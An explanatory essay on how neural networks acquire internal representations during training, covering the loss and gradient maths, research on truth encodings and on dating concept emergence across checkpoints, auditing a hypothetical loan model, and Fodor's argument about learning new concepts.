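# How to understand and audit the representations that AI systems acquire in training

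## What representations, concepts and beliefs are, and what training is

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, get their abilities from data. A training procedure feeds the network examples, scores its output, and adjusts the network's internal settings to improve the score. Researchers who look inside a trained network find states that vary with things outside it, such as the language of a sentence, whether a picture contains a cat, or whether a statement is true. Many of them call these states representations, and a few also speak of beliefs.

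A person who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites may check the source, compare the claim with what she knows about molluscs, and decide whether to accept it, though people also absorb many claims without weighing them. When a language model answers a question about garden snails correctly, it relies on training that adjusted its parameters to better predict the words of some text, without checking whether the text was true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text used in the first stage of training has no "true/false" labels, so the model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. The finished model can still answer, infer and advise much as if it believed the claim about snails. Whether it does believe it, and in what sense, depends on how we define several terms that people often use loosely.

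### How a network computes, and what training changes

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and hands the resulting list to the next layer. In its plainest form a layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, f is the nonlinear function and h is the outgoing list. The numbers in W and b are the weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, NTIA, uses an official definition of them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, whatever the input. The list h is the activation at that layer, and it changes with every input. The transformer, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the design of most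 leading general-purpose models, adds machinery for passing information between the positions in a text, but the division into lasting weights and passing activations is the same.

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output was. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, a token, which may be a fragment of a word). The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training gradient gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training procedure changes the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with new batches of text a very large number of times.

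Suppose the training text contains an old sentence saying that phlogiston escapes from burning wood. The model lowers its loss by making "wood" more probable after "burning", just as it would if the sentence were true. Truth affects the result only to the extent that true sentences are more frequent or fit better with the rest of the text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that where the data give no way to tell an incorrect statement from a fact, ordinary statistical pressure will produce false output. A model that hardly ever misspells a word can still invent a date of birth, because spelling follows regular patterns and birthdays do not.

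This long first stage is pretraining. Finetuning is any further training of the same network, either on smaller and more selected material or to raise a score called a reward, rather than lower a loss. Some rewards depend on whether an answer matches a key, so they reflect somebody's judgement of what is true. But that judgement affects training only through the score, and the weights change in whatever direction raises it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find out roughly when a given internal state first appeared.

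### Representation, vehicle and content

Machine learning researchers may call almost any activation a "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts existing usage into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. The next level also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format the rest of the system could easily use, or both. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but not in an easily usable format, because later stages of the visual system must do a lot of processing to extract it. The most demanding level requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state causally affects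 later processing. Baker and colleagues don't call any level the correct one, because each suits some kind of research.

The permissive level is too weak for an audit. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. An account based on information alone also cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is, yet the statistical dependence between the scene and her brain state is as strong as in anyone else.

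A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and affects what the system does because it stands for that thing. This is close to a set of criteria from the philosopher Harding, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases as information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like the first two but drops the third, on the ground that representing or misrepresenting something does not explain anything on its own. That may be right about explanation, but an auditor has a separate reason to keep the third criterion, because a finding that a model has something wrong makes no sense unless its states can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a possible error of this kind,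 in which a network that nearly implements a test for whether two inputs are the same treats two different inputs as the same. This helps explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The content is what that state represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input. Conflating the two is a problem because finding out which contents a model represents requires different experiments from finding out which of its states carry them.

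It is safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle of a representation, not for its content. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that someone proposes as the vehicle of one content. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight to see what changes downstream.

### Having a concept and accepting a claim

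A concept is a reusable representation of a kind, a property or an individual. In *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024) defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Someone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can normally also think that dogs are resplendent and cats are insipid. To apply the definition to a network, we have to drop consciousness, but we can keep recombination. Many representations can't be freely recombined. Shea observes that English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories without needing a representation of /r/ that they could reason with. Similarly, a network might contain a state that separates French from English but affects only spelling, which would make it a representation but hardly a concept.

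According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), some philosophers identify concepts with abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about cats, while others identify them with abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, and looking for a concept inside a network makes the most straightforward sense on that view. Someone who held the abilities view would mostly study what the network can do.

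A person can have a concept of something and still hold false beliefs about it. Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles may still be thinking about arthritis. Shea therefore distinguishes a concept from the "conceptions" attached to it, which are the stored information that a thinker uses to sort and reason about the things the concept refers to. Much of that information may be false.

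A person can have a concept without believing that anything answers to it. Eighteenth-century chemists held that all combustible bodies contain a substance, phlogiston, which they release when they burn. Chemists gave up the theory before the end of the century, after Lavoisier's experiments. *Conceptual Corruption* (2022), in discussing whether concepts can be lost, notes that a chemist today needs the concept of phlogiston in order to deny that there is any. The word surely meant something, though one could argue that it was meant for a role in explaining combustion which nothing could ever have filled, so that the concept "never got off the ground". If it meant something like "the substance released in combustion", the old chemists' statements about phlogiston were false, which is what most people would want to say about them.

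The philosopher Byrne holds that anyone who believes something about X has the concept X. The phlogiston case shows that the converse fails, since a person can acquire the concept of phlogiston without accepting that phlogiston exists. Belief-fixing is the process by which a system comes to accept a claim, as distinct from understanding it. The same distinction applies to language models. A model trained on the history of chemistry may well have a reusable representation of phlogiston that helps it answer questions about eighteenth-century theories, while it treats "phlogiston exists" as false in every answer about real fires. A feature for phlogiston would be active whether or not the model accepted that claim, so the feature's activity doesn't show whether the model accepts it.

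The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing as, roughly, taking something to be the case. Most contemporary philosophers count belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition, or what a sentence expresses. People can also hope, fear or doubt the same proposition. On the representational view, a subject believes a proposition P when it has a representation of P that plays a belief-like role, for instance by being available for relevant inferences and for working out how to reach a goal.

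A list of the concepts active in a network isn't enough to tell which proposition the network represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition isn't enough to tell the system's attitude to it either. A system might represent that a group of people is unsuccessful as a fact, as a goal, or as a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers also places two forms of belief in different parts of a network. A standing belief, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and a judgement active at the moment would be in the activations.

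A model's answer is weak evidence that it has a lasting belief. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different answers, all wrong. Guessing explains those answers better than a stored claim does. OpenAI also compared two of its models on a set of factual questions. One declined to answer 52% of them, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Most scoreboards count only right answers, which rewards guessing.

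There is no agreed theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges. Dispositionalists think that belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, and that inner representations matter only because they support it. Other philosophers object to applying the word to machines at all. Chalmers suggests avoiding part of this dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind. Even a thermostat can have one, since it plausibly represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature. Similarly, the term "belief-like representation" means a representation that a system treats as true across many tasks, and leaves open whether the system is conscious or believes as people do.

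### Cause, content and acceptance

An audit is a structured investigation that reports a finding about a model, the evidence for it, and an error rate. An audit of a representation has to address what caused the model's internal state, what that state represents, and whether the model treats that content as true.

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to draft loan recommendations. An auditor finds a direction in the model's activations along which values rise whenever an application comes from a certain district.

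The auditor has to establish which part of training produced the state. It may have come from pretraining text or from the bank's finetuning on past decisions, and comparing checkpoints from before and after the finetuning would narrow this down. To attribute the state to particular records, the auditor has to show that it would not have formed, or would have been weaker, without them. Finding a document that mentions the district does not show this.

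The model's internal state may represent something other than the applicant's district. Suppose applicants from that district also tend to be poor and to belong to one ethnic group. A probe trained on ordinary applications cannot show which of the three the state represents, because they occur together in its data. The auditor needs cases where they don't, such as rich applicants from the district and poor ones from elsewhere, and has to specify in advance what would count as the state misrepresenting an applicant. Philosophers disagree about what ultimately determines a representation's content, so careful auditors will report which rival interpretations they have ruled out.

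Even if the auditor finds a state that represents a whole proposition, such as that applicants from this district default more often, this doesn't show that the model accepts it. The model may represent the proposition only because a letter in the file alleges it. To show that the model treats it as true, the auditor would need to find that the model uses it as a premise in many tasks, for example both when making its recommendation and when estimating the bank's losses, including tasks where nobody has mentioned it. Criteria for belief differ on how much of this evidence is enough.

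Researchers have conflated the last two questions. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether an input sentence was true, and that one team described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Such decoding shows that the activations carry information about truth. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if it also drives behaviour that fits its content. Later experimenters addressed this objection by intervening on the states they had found.

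These questions are separate, but their answers can be related. Some theories hold that a state's learning history helps determine its content, so on those theories evidence about the state's cause is also evidence about its content. Acceptance may not depend on cause in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief distinguishes a belief's typical causes from its typical effects, and a dispositionalist defines belief only by the effects. On that view, a claim that a developer deliberately planted in a model could be as belief-like as one the model learned from encyclopedias, and proof of the planting would not show that the model accepts the claim.

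## How training builds representations and when they appear

A language model's last layer outputs one score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i. Researchers call the loss −ln p_y, where y is the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss. Putting the first formula into the second gives

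L = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

To find the gradient, we ask how L changes when one score z_i rises slightly. The logarithm of the sum rises at the rate exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i again. The term −z_y falls at the rate 1 if i is the token in the text, and otherwise stays the same. So

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

where the target t_i is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. The gradient at the scores is the predicted probability minus the target.

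Suppose a model has processed the words "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney, and 0.1 to everything else combined. The table shows the loss and gradient for two possible continuations.

| Next word in the text | Loss | Gradient for Canberra, Sydney, other |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) |
| Canberra | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) |

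Each training step moves against the gradient. If the next word is Sydney, the step lowers the score for Canberra and raises the one for Sydney. If training could change the scores directly, and subtracted a tenth of the gradient, the probability of Canberra would fall from 0.600 to 0.573 and that of Sydney would rise from 0.300 to 0.326. The false sentence has a larger effect than the true one only because the model gave it a lower probability, since training applies the same rule to both and that rule has no term for truth.

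Training changes the scores by changing the weights. If the last layer computes the scores z = Wh from the activations h, then the gradient for the weight that connects h_j to score i is (p_i − t_i)h_j. The gradient for h_j is Σ_i W_ij(p_i − t_i), and its sign shows whether a slightly higher or lower h_j would have reduced the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation passes the gradient for h back to the previous layer, uses it to calculate the changes to that layer's weights, and repeats this until it reaches the first layer.

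Internal representations come from this backward pass, without anyone deciding what h_j should stand for. If a number that is high in passages about Australia would help predict city names, currencies and animals, training on many different sentences will push the earlier weights toward producing it, and the small effects add up. A change that helps with one sentence but hurts with others tends to cancel out. Nicholas Shea has used networks that learn in roughly this way to argue that new concepts can be learned.

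### How truth can still affect the result

Over many texts with the same beginning, the average gradient for token i is p_i − q_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives token i and q_i is the fraction of those texts in which it comes next. The gradient is zero when p_i equals q_i, so the best predictor gives each token a probability equal to how often it comes next in the texts. If four-fifths of the texts continue with Canberra and one-fifth with Sydney, the best possible average loss is 0.50. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would be closer to the truth but have a higher average loss, 0.93.

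The model doesn't have to give the same answer everywhere, though, because its predictions depend on the earlier text. When a geography textbook names the capital of Australia, the next word is nearly always Canberra, but after "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is" it is nearly always Sydney. A model that distinguishes these contexts will have a lower loss than one that assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in all of them. An efficient way to do this is to store the actual capital along with some indication of how reliable the speaker is. The stored fact also helps the model predict sentences that weren't in its training data, such as one about where the Australian parliament sits. Truth affects the weights indirectly, because what people write depends partly on what is true.

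*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a model can gain by tracking reliability. It assumes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is then more likely than most to go on to say that the earth is flat, so a model that registers the first falsehood can better predict the second.

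Their evidence for this from real text is thin. They used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned, and kept only the labels that were certain. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "false". Two mentions from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). But such labels generally record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a merger failed could therefore have the merger labelled "false", even though the article asserts nothing false.

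Their mathematical argument is cleaner. Each training example in their artificial data has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in a country followed by its capital. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second. When there are very many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the second attribute by

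H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

Distinguishing true examples from false ones reduces the loss by 0.69 if half the examples are true, but by only about 0.06 if 99% are. Small transformers still learned to make the distinction when 99% of their training examples were true. They memorised the individual associations within a few steps, and much later developed a direction in their activations that separated true from false examples.

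Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a one-layer version. The network combines the attribute it predicted with the one in the text, with opposite signs, so when the two match they mostly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which makes the next prediction more confident. "True" here means only "the attribute that usually follows this subject", so the mechanism could not distinguish a fact from a popular error. The structure also formed in this version when every training example was true, so it may be partly a by-product of how the network stores associations, and not always a response to unreliable text. When all the examples were true but the network could learn where to attend, it soon stopped attending to the first pair altogether.

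These results depend on truth being more frequent than any one falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that advantage by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would split its probability equally between the two solutions.

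The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates any preference for truth. If half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each error, so it passes every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up the probability of every error his program could have generated, an average of 12 per problem. With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% of the total in a model with 86 million parameters. The pairwise test on the same model gave 87.4%. Three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on this corpus, though the measure is biased downwards for small models.

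But when one consistent false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the model preferred the correct solution in only 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and in nearly half once Krestnikov had allowed for the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When false solutions made up 60% of the examples, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it preferred the false one in 90%. He also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half the time replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". These models showed no preference for the originals.

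Errors did not have to follow a single rule to lower the correct share. In models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov let a visible digit in the problem determine which of several errors would appear. The correct share was between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors, though the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error the digit selected. A consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution was an exception to the general pattern, with a correct share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

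This is a preprint by one author, on small models and mostly artificial mathematics, and its current version withdraws the claim about compression that remains in its title. It does give a reason to doubt that training filters out falsehood as such. Training puts scattered mistakes at some disadvantage because the model cannot predict them, but a myth that everybody repeats in the same form is as predictable as a fact.

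### How training by reward differs

Pretraining uses text that somebody else wrote. In training by reward, the model produces an answer, and a person, a program or another model scores it. In the simplest version, the gradient at the scores is

(r − b)(p_i − t_i)

where r is the reward, b is the average reward, and t_i is now 1 for the answer that the model produced. Most real systems add refinements, often including a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

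If the answer key in the Australian example gives 1 to Canberra and 0 to anything else, the average reward is 0.6. When the model answers Sydney, r − b is −0.6, and the gradient is −0.6 × (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) = (−0.36, 0.42, −0.06). Moving against the gradient raises the score for Canberra and lowers the score for Sydney. Sydney becomes less probable because the key marks it as wrong, whereas pretraining on a sentence that names Sydney makes it more probable.

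With a correct answer key, training therefore depends on the truth in a way that pretraining doesn't, but only through r. If a human rater thinks that Sydney is Australia's capital, the same procedure will train the model to say so.

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, while unrestricted reward training moves them towards giving all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly better than the others. Reward can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, so a short period of reward training may often change how a model uses its existing representations without building many new ones, though this would need to be checked for each model.

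### Comparing checkpoints

A model learns a concept over many training steps, so the training log doesn't record when the concept appeared. Researchers have to compare saved checkpoints, and the simplest way is to train a probe on each one and see when accuracy rises. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, point out that this method relies on an assumption nobody has independently validated, that changes in probe accuracy track how the model acquires the concept.

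The study covered Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two openly available language models with about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It used 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, and tested for 12 properties, including part of speech, type of named entity and how common a word is. The researchers trained a probe for each property and subtracted the score of a control probe trained on random labels, to avoid giving credit for memorised words.

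They also measured how the prediction loss bears on the directions that the probe uses. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss at each layer's activations. Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the squared length of this gradient lies in the probe's directions, and compared it with what a random set of directions would capture:

engagement = log₂(share / (k/d))

Here k is the number of directions in the probe's subspace and d is the number of dimensions in the layer. A value of 1 means twice the share expected by chance. Concept Energy is this value minus the same quantity for the control probe. When it is high, small changes along the concept's directions make an unusually large difference to the loss.

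Whether Concept Energy rises before probe accuracy depends on how its timing is measured. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. But the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. About 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers also had more than one peak, so the loss can affect a concept again long after a probe has stopped improving.

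Word frequency is the clearest case against relying on probes. Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble the raw frequencies of words, then diverge from them as the model makes more use of context. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 256, but probes could still read word frequency from the activations about as well after that step as before. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay high while the behaviour one might associate with it fades. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Concept Energy measures the geometry of the gradient and doesn't show that the model relies on the concept. Any error in the directions identified by the probe also affects Concept Energy.

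Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, look for the point at which a feature begins to affect the output. To do so they need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no way to match their entries. A crosscoder is a version that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

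f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

In these formulas x_c is the activation at checkpoint c for some token, and f is a single list of feature values that all the checkpoints share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrix E_c for turning activations into features and its own matrix D_c for turning features back into activations. Training lowers the quantity

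Σ_c |x_c − x̂_c|² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i |D_c,i|

where D_c,i is the vector that feature i contributes at checkpoint c. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises active features in proportion to the length of their vectors, so if a checkpoint has no use for a feature, its vector there tends to become short.

Bayazit and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributes to choosing the grammatically correct verb form, as in "the dogs bark" rather than "the dogs barks". A feature's effect is the change in the log-probability gap between the wrong and right forms when the feature is set to zero. Its relative effect at a checkpoint is the absolute value of that effect divided by the sum of the absolute values at all the checkpoints compared. A feature with relative effects of (0, 0, 1) at three checkpoints affects the choice only at the last one.

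They applied this to the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM), using crosscoders with 16,384 features each. In Pythia, accuracy on agreement tests rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to specific word fragments, such as "-ans" or "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points, so nearly all of its influence came after accuracy had levelled off. A feature for the fragment "man" had a less orderly history, mattering at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion.

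During BLOOM's training, features that served one language were gradually replaced by features that served several, such as one that responds to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". By the end, the European languages shared many of their most important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. People named these features by looking at the passages that activated them most, which involves some judgement. The experimenters estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn, so the results do not strictly prove cause. They also compared only a few checkpoints at a time, so they can only place a change within an interval.

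A feature may contribute to an output without being enough to produce it. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how much of an activation a model can do without. They studied seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that fill in missing words (two sizes of EuroBERT, and ModernCamemBERT). For each model, they split the activations from six layers at eight checkpoints into components, using four standard mathematical methods. They then learned a mask that multiplies each component by a number between 0 and 1, and ran the model on what was left. They trained the mask to balance preserving some target against keeping the sum of these numbers small.

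The amount that had to stay depended heavily on the target. A mask chosen to rebuild the activation itself kept 73.0% of the possible total. One chosen to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6% and reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. This second mask rebuilt the activation hardly better than simply using the activation's average, so most of the variation in an activation made little difference to the predictions being tested. The exact size of the gap calls for some caution, because Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for all targets, which can prune harder when the target's own loss is numerically smaller. They list target scaling among the possible causes of the gap.

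Despite its title, the study doesn't establish when concepts become sufficient, because it sets no threshold for sufficiency and doesn't follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. The masks disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less at later checkpoints in the smaller EuroBERT. The components come from a mathematical decomposition, so they aren't concepts in the ordinary sense, and many may have no description in words.

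An altogether different proposal uses no labels and no test of behaviour. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a set of movable cluster centres to a network's activations, without letting them influence the network. At first all the centres sit together at the average activation. How tightly each cluster fits its points depends on a number β, its precision. The centres become unstable and start to separate when β passes

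β_c = 1 / λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. Mathematicians call such a split a bifurcation. Roughly, one narrow cluster can no longer cover activations that are so widely spread, and several do better. Yang defines the emergence of a concept as the moment when this first happens.

Yang tested the idea on small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97. Such networks often show "grokking", in which they memorise the training examples, perform badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. In his main set of three runs, β passed β_c at about step 37, memorisation was complete at about step 253, and the networks generalised at about step 8,900. The delay depended on weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. With a tenth of the original weight decay, generalisation took about 147,000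 steps. With no weight decay, β passed β_c at step 36, but the networks had not generalised after 50,000 steps.

Yang also reports a "feature lottery". He trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from Pythia-160M and measured each feature's purity, meaning how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. The tenth of features that scored best after 5% of the autoencoder's training had an average purity of 0.82 at the end. The worst tenth had 0.47, and chance would give 0.22. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the result dates events in the autoencoder's training, not the model's. Yang's method also can't easily date events in the model's training, because the activations of Pythia-160M vary so much more in some directions than in others that the cluster centres are already past the critical point at the start.

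### What counts as acquired

These methods can give very different dates for what seems to be one ability. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose most steeply at step 297 (about 0.6 billion tokens) and Concept Energy first peaked at step 357 (about 0.7 billion), which they count as coinciding. The model's grammatical accuracy rose most steeply at step 1,414 (about 2.8 billion). In the larger Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found high accuracy by 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing up to the last checkpoint, at about 286 billion tokens (step 143,000). One could defend any of these as the time when Pythia learned agreement, or say that the question needs to be more specific.

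Yang's definition is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The network without weight decay passed his critical point but never generalised while he observed it. If passing that point were acquisition, this network would have acquired a structure it showed no sign of using. Yang's more careful wording, that a network becomes "eligible" to generalise at the critical point, better describes what he measured. Passing the point also shows only that activations could divide into clusters, and doesn't identify what the clusters represent.

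The other definitions roughly match the levels of representation that Baker and colleagues distinguish. A rise in probe accuracy shows that information has become easy to read. The relative effects of crosscoder features and the masks of Bernas and colleagues concern whether the model uses the information, which is a stronger requirement, although a feature can affect the output without being sufficient for it. Concept Energy fits neither level exactly, because a loss can be sensitive to a direction that the model does not yet use well. None of the four studies tests for cases where a state misrepresents something, so none of them shows when a representation in the full sense appears.

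The choice of definition can change an audit's finding. Suppose that pretraining gave the bank's loan model information about applicants' districts, and the bank's finetuning made its recommendations depend on that information. A probe for the applicant's district might be 95% accurate both before and after finetuning, and an auditor who relied on it might conclude that the bank's records did not contribute to the problem. Removing the internal state could reveal the change, because it would alter the loan recommendation only in the later checkpoint.

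## Whether a new concept can be learned at all

Training gives a network new internal states, some of which seem to represent things. Long before today's networks existed, philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether people can learn new concepts. For more than thirty years, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor maintained that nobody learns a new primitive concept, because learning one would require already having it. If he was right, networks don't learn such concepts either, and what training does to them needs another name.

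### Fodor's argument

In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) retell Fodor's example of a card-sorting experiment. An experimenter asks a woman to say which cards are "flurg" and tells her after each card whether she was right. She first guesses that the flurg cards are the ones with circles. She drops that guess when a card with a red circle turns out not to be flurg, and eventually settles on the green cards. She needed the concept GREEN (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) to form the correct hypothesis, and even to register the evidence for it, so she learned only which of her existing concepts the experimenter had in mind.

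The general argument, in a form close to the one in Clatterbuck and Gentry's *Learning incommensurate concepts*, is this:

1. To learn something is to form a hypothesis about it and confirm that hypothesis from experience.
2. To learn the concept X is therefore to confirm a hypothesis about which things are X.
3. A learner can confirm a hypothesis only if she can already represent it.
4. To represent a hypothesis about which things are X, she needs either the concept X or other concepts that together define it.
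5. If X is primitive, no other concepts define it.
6. So a learner who can represent the hypothesis about a primitive concept already has that concept, and cannot learn it.

This leaves room for learning complex concepts such as BIG BLACK CAT, which a person can assemble from simpler ones. How much room depends on how many concepts have definitions, and Fodor thought very few do. One of his examples is the verb "paint". It can't just mean covering something with paint, because an exploding paint factory may cover bystanders in paint without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't help, since someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes in paint hasn't painted them. Nor is it enough that the agent intends to cover the surface. Michelangelo intended to cover the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but according to Fodor he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting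 the ceiling. If covering the surface must be the agent's main intention, the definition wrongly counts Michelangelo as painting his brush when he dips it, because at that moment he mainly intends to cover its tip.

Fodor concluded in 1981 that nearly all the concepts we express with single words are primitive, and therefore innate. An adult who knows 60,000 words would have at least that many innate concepts, including CARBURETTOR. An innate concept may stay unused until experience triggers it, but the trigger need not be evidence for anything, so in principle the sight of a swan could trigger the concept SATURN.

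The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that evolution could not have given us the concept of a carburettor. That is a good reason to think the argument fails somewhere, but as Laurence and Margolis complain, it doesn't show which premise is false.

In *LOT 2* (2008), his second book on the "language of thought", Fodor dropped the claim about definitions and extended the argument to complex concepts. Suppose someone learns the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by confirming the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. She must already be able to think of something as green or triangular to consider that hypothesis, and according to Fodor anyone who can do that already has the concept. He concluded that nobody learns any concept, simple or complex.

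Fodor no longer concluded that all concepts are innate, however, because people might acquire concepts without learning them. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes the two stages he proposed. A person first learns a stereotype, a rough summary of what typical instances are like, by ordinary induction. Then a biological process that involves no reasoning takes her brain from the stereotype to a concept that is "locked" to the property the instances share. Fodor gave few details of this second stage, but he suggested that it might resemble a landscape with attractors, in which a state that comes close enough to a low point slides into it.

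Fodor thus put the step that produces a concept in the same class as brain surgery, swallowing a pill or a lucky blow to the head, which might also give someone a concept without her learning it. He called such processes "brute-causal". Most of his critics have tried to find a way to acquire concepts that is neither brute-causal nor a test of a hypothesis.

### Sustaining mechanisms

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, think that there are many ways to learn without testing a hypothesis. Someone who memorises a telephone number learns it without forming a hypothesis about it and looking for evidence. Someone who already has the concepts BLACK and SWAN can form the concept BLACK SWAN the first time she sees a black swan, because her visual system registers the combination.

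Margolis and Laurence also deny that testing hypotheses about complex concepts is circular. They imagine a dancer who watches her classmates perform a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She corrects her idea of the sequence several times, until she sees that she has left out only one move, casting up before the final turn. She has then confirmed what the right concept must contain before she puts it together. Fodor could answer that realising "my last version plus one move" is already a way of thinking of the whole dance. But Margolis and Laurence also argue that learning can take time, so if the dancer forms a concept halfway through and confirms it later, she may still have learned it.

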